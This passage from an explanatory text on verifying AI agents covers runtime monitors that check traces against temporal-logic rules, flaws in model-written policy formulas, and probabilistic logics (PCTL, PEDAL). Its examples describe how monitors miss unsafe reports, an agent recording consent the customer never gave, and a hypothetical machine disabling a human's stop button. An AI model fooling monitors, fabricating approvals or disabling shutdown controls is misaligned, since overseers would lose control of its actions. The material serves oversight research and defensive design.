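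Labels can also leave out something the rule needs. Ferrando tested a rule that an agent may report on an incident only after approval for that same incident. When the events lacked incident numbers, the monitor accepted a report on incident B after an approval for incident A. Ferrando's exact condition for avoiding such errors is that any two traces that look the same to a monitor must call for the same verdict. Otherwise, the monitor will misjudge at least one of them. In another experiment, one monitor checked the order of events and another checked the contents of reports. Each alone let through two of six unsafe requests, but together they stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe ones.

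Approvals need particular care. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, a special tool records the customer's approval in the trace. If the agent decides when to call this tool, it could misread "I'll think about it" as consent and record the approval that its next call requires. The formula would then be true of the trace even though the customer had not agreed.

The formula can be wrong too, and companies will often want a language model to write it. Suppose a model translates the payment rule as G(approve → F pay). This formula is well-formed and uses the right words, but it requires a payment after every approval and permits unapproved payments. A less obvious mistake is to write ¬pay U approve without the second half of the correct formula. That version prevents unapproved payments, but it also requires an approval in every session, even if the customer only asks about opening hours.

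On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues got a better result with temporal rules when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for Agent-C from the shop's policy. With these rules, the small model Qwen3-8B obeyed the policy in every task and completed 42.1% of them, the same as with the hand-written rules, though the generated rules contained some superfluous checks. This test covered one clear policy and one set of tasks, so it is weak evidence about messier policies. In ContrAgent, a language model drafts the contracts, the system translates each formula back into English, and a person reviews it before use. This helps catch mistakes like the reversed payment rule, which is easy to spot in English.

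Even when rules are translated correctly, counting them all equally can be misleading. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 attempted each task four times, and it completed no task all four times without breaking a rule. Most violations were of a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains all four times without a violation.

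### Chance inside the model

A monitor can stop a forbidden call, but its formula does not express how likely the agent is to attempt one. A model with probabilities can. Suppose the human at the stop button always waits, and at each step the machine disables the button with probability 0.01, regardless of what happened before. The probability that the button still works after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This probability first falls below one half after 69 steps.

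Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces CTL's operators for "on every history" and "on some history" with an operator for probability. The formula P≥p[ψ] is true in a state if a history that starts there satisfies ψ with probability at least p. With G≤100 for "in every state from now until 100 steps from now", we have:

- P≥0.36[G≤100 live] is true in mode live.
- P≥0.5[G≤100 live] is false there.

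To check a formula with a time limit, a computer works through the steps one at a time, multiplying by 0.99 at each. If there is no time limit, it solves an equation instead. Let x be the probability that a live button eventually goes dead. Either the machine cuts now, or it does not and the situation stays the same, so x = 0.01 + 0.99x. The only solution is x = 1, so P≥1[F dead] is true. The CTL formula for "on every history, F dead" is still false, because the history in which the machine never cuts is possible, even though it has probability zero.

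A small risk at every step can therefore satisfy a strict-looking requirement. Suppose a designer demands that whenever the button is not dead, the probability that it survives the next step is at least 99%:

⟪∅⟫G(¬dead → P≥0.99[X ¬dead])

This machine satisfies the formula, although its button will eventually go dead with probability 1. A requirement covering the whole period of use, such as P≥0.99[G≤100 ¬dead], would have excluded it.

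These calculations assume that the human always waits. If the human is free to choose, the probability of a dead button within 100 steps depends on the human's strategy. It is 0 if the human presses at once and about 0.63 if the human never presses. A cautious designer would require the formula to hold for every human strategy.

### Doubts about the program

So far, the machine in the example has behaved randomly, with probabilities we know exactly. Now consider a machine with a fixed program that either never cuts the button or cuts it at the first opportunity. An engineer who has read most of the code is 99% sure that it never cuts. The risk of a cut at the first step is again 1%. But if the human keeps waiting, the probability that the button is live after 100 steps is 0.99 instead of 0.37, because a machine that did not cut at the first step never will.

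Logan's logic PEDAL describes doubts of this second kind. A PEDAL model fixes the states and the basic statements true in each, as in PDL, but leaves open which transitions the atomic programs make and assigns probabilities to the possibilities. The formula Pr(φ) ≥ q is true in a state if the possibilities that make φ true there have a total probability of at least q. The aim is to derive confidence in a whole program from confidence in its parts, since testing and code review usually give engineers confidence rather than proof.

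In Logan's example, Anne has examined two programs, p and q, and is 60% sure of each of these claims:

- (i) Wherever A is true, every run of p ends with B true: A → [p]B.
- (ii) Wherever C is true, every run of q ends with D true: C → [q]D.

The combined program r is (A?;p) ∪ (C?;q), which runs p if A is true or q if C is true. How sure should Anne be of (iii), that every run of r ends with B or D true?

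1. Claim (i) is false with probability at most 0.4, and so is claim (ii).
2. The probability that at least one of them is false is therefore at most 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.
3. So both are true with probability at least 0.2.
4. If both are true, (iii) is true. A run of r is either a run of p from a state where A holds, which ends with B, or a run of q from a state where C holds, which ends with D.
5. So (iii) is true with probability at least 0.2.

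Nothing higher follows from the two judgements, because the following case is consistent with both.

| How the programs behave | Probability | (i) | (ii) | (iii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only p works as claimed | 40% | true | false | false |
| both work as claimed | 20% | true | true | true |
| only q works as claimed | 40% | false | true | false |

(Logan prints the weights as 40%, 40% and 20%, which would make Anne 80% sure of the first claim. The weights in the table give the intended result.)

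Logan writes that without further information Anne "ought not be more than 20% sure" of the combined claim. The 20% is a lower bound on the claim's probability, not an upper limit. If p and q fail independently, both work with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the combination is at least 36% likely to work. If they always work or fail together, for example because they share a library, the probability is at least 60%. It can even be 100%, because q might make B true whenever it fails to make D true, and p might do the reverse. Knowing any of this would count as further information, and Logan's point is that Anne owes an explanation if she is more than 20% sure without it.

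By the same reasoning, if a program has n parts and we are confident to degree c in each, our confidence in all of them together is guaranteed to be at least 1 − n(1 − c), or zero if that is negative. With 95% confidence in each part, the guarantee is 50% for ten parts and zero for twenty.

PEDAL covers only uncertainty about programs. One of its axioms assigns probability 0 or 1 to every statement without a program operator, so PEDAL cannot represent the human at the stop button who thinks the task is probably harmless. Its formulas also cannot put a probability inside a program operator, so they cannot express "after the test, Anne will be 90% sure".

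Logan proves that the axioms and rules are complete, but one of the rules is infinitary, which means that it needs infinitely many premises. For r greater than 0, it allows the following step:

- from A → Pr(φ) ≥ r − 1/k, for every whole number k ≥ 1/r,
- infer A → Pr(φ) ≥ r.

In other words, if the probability is at least r minus every fraction of this form, it is at least r. No finite set of the premises is enough, because any such set is compatible with a probability slightly below r. People can often see that a pattern holds for every k, but a program that checks proofs line by line would never finish checking the premises. This limits the automation of PEDAL as a whole, but not the calculation of the 20% bound, which has a finite proof.

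Logan suggests two ways to avoid the rule but leaves both to future work. If only finitely many probabilities were allowed, such as whole percentages, a finite set of axioms would probably be enough, as it is for some similar logics. Limiting the number of states might also work.
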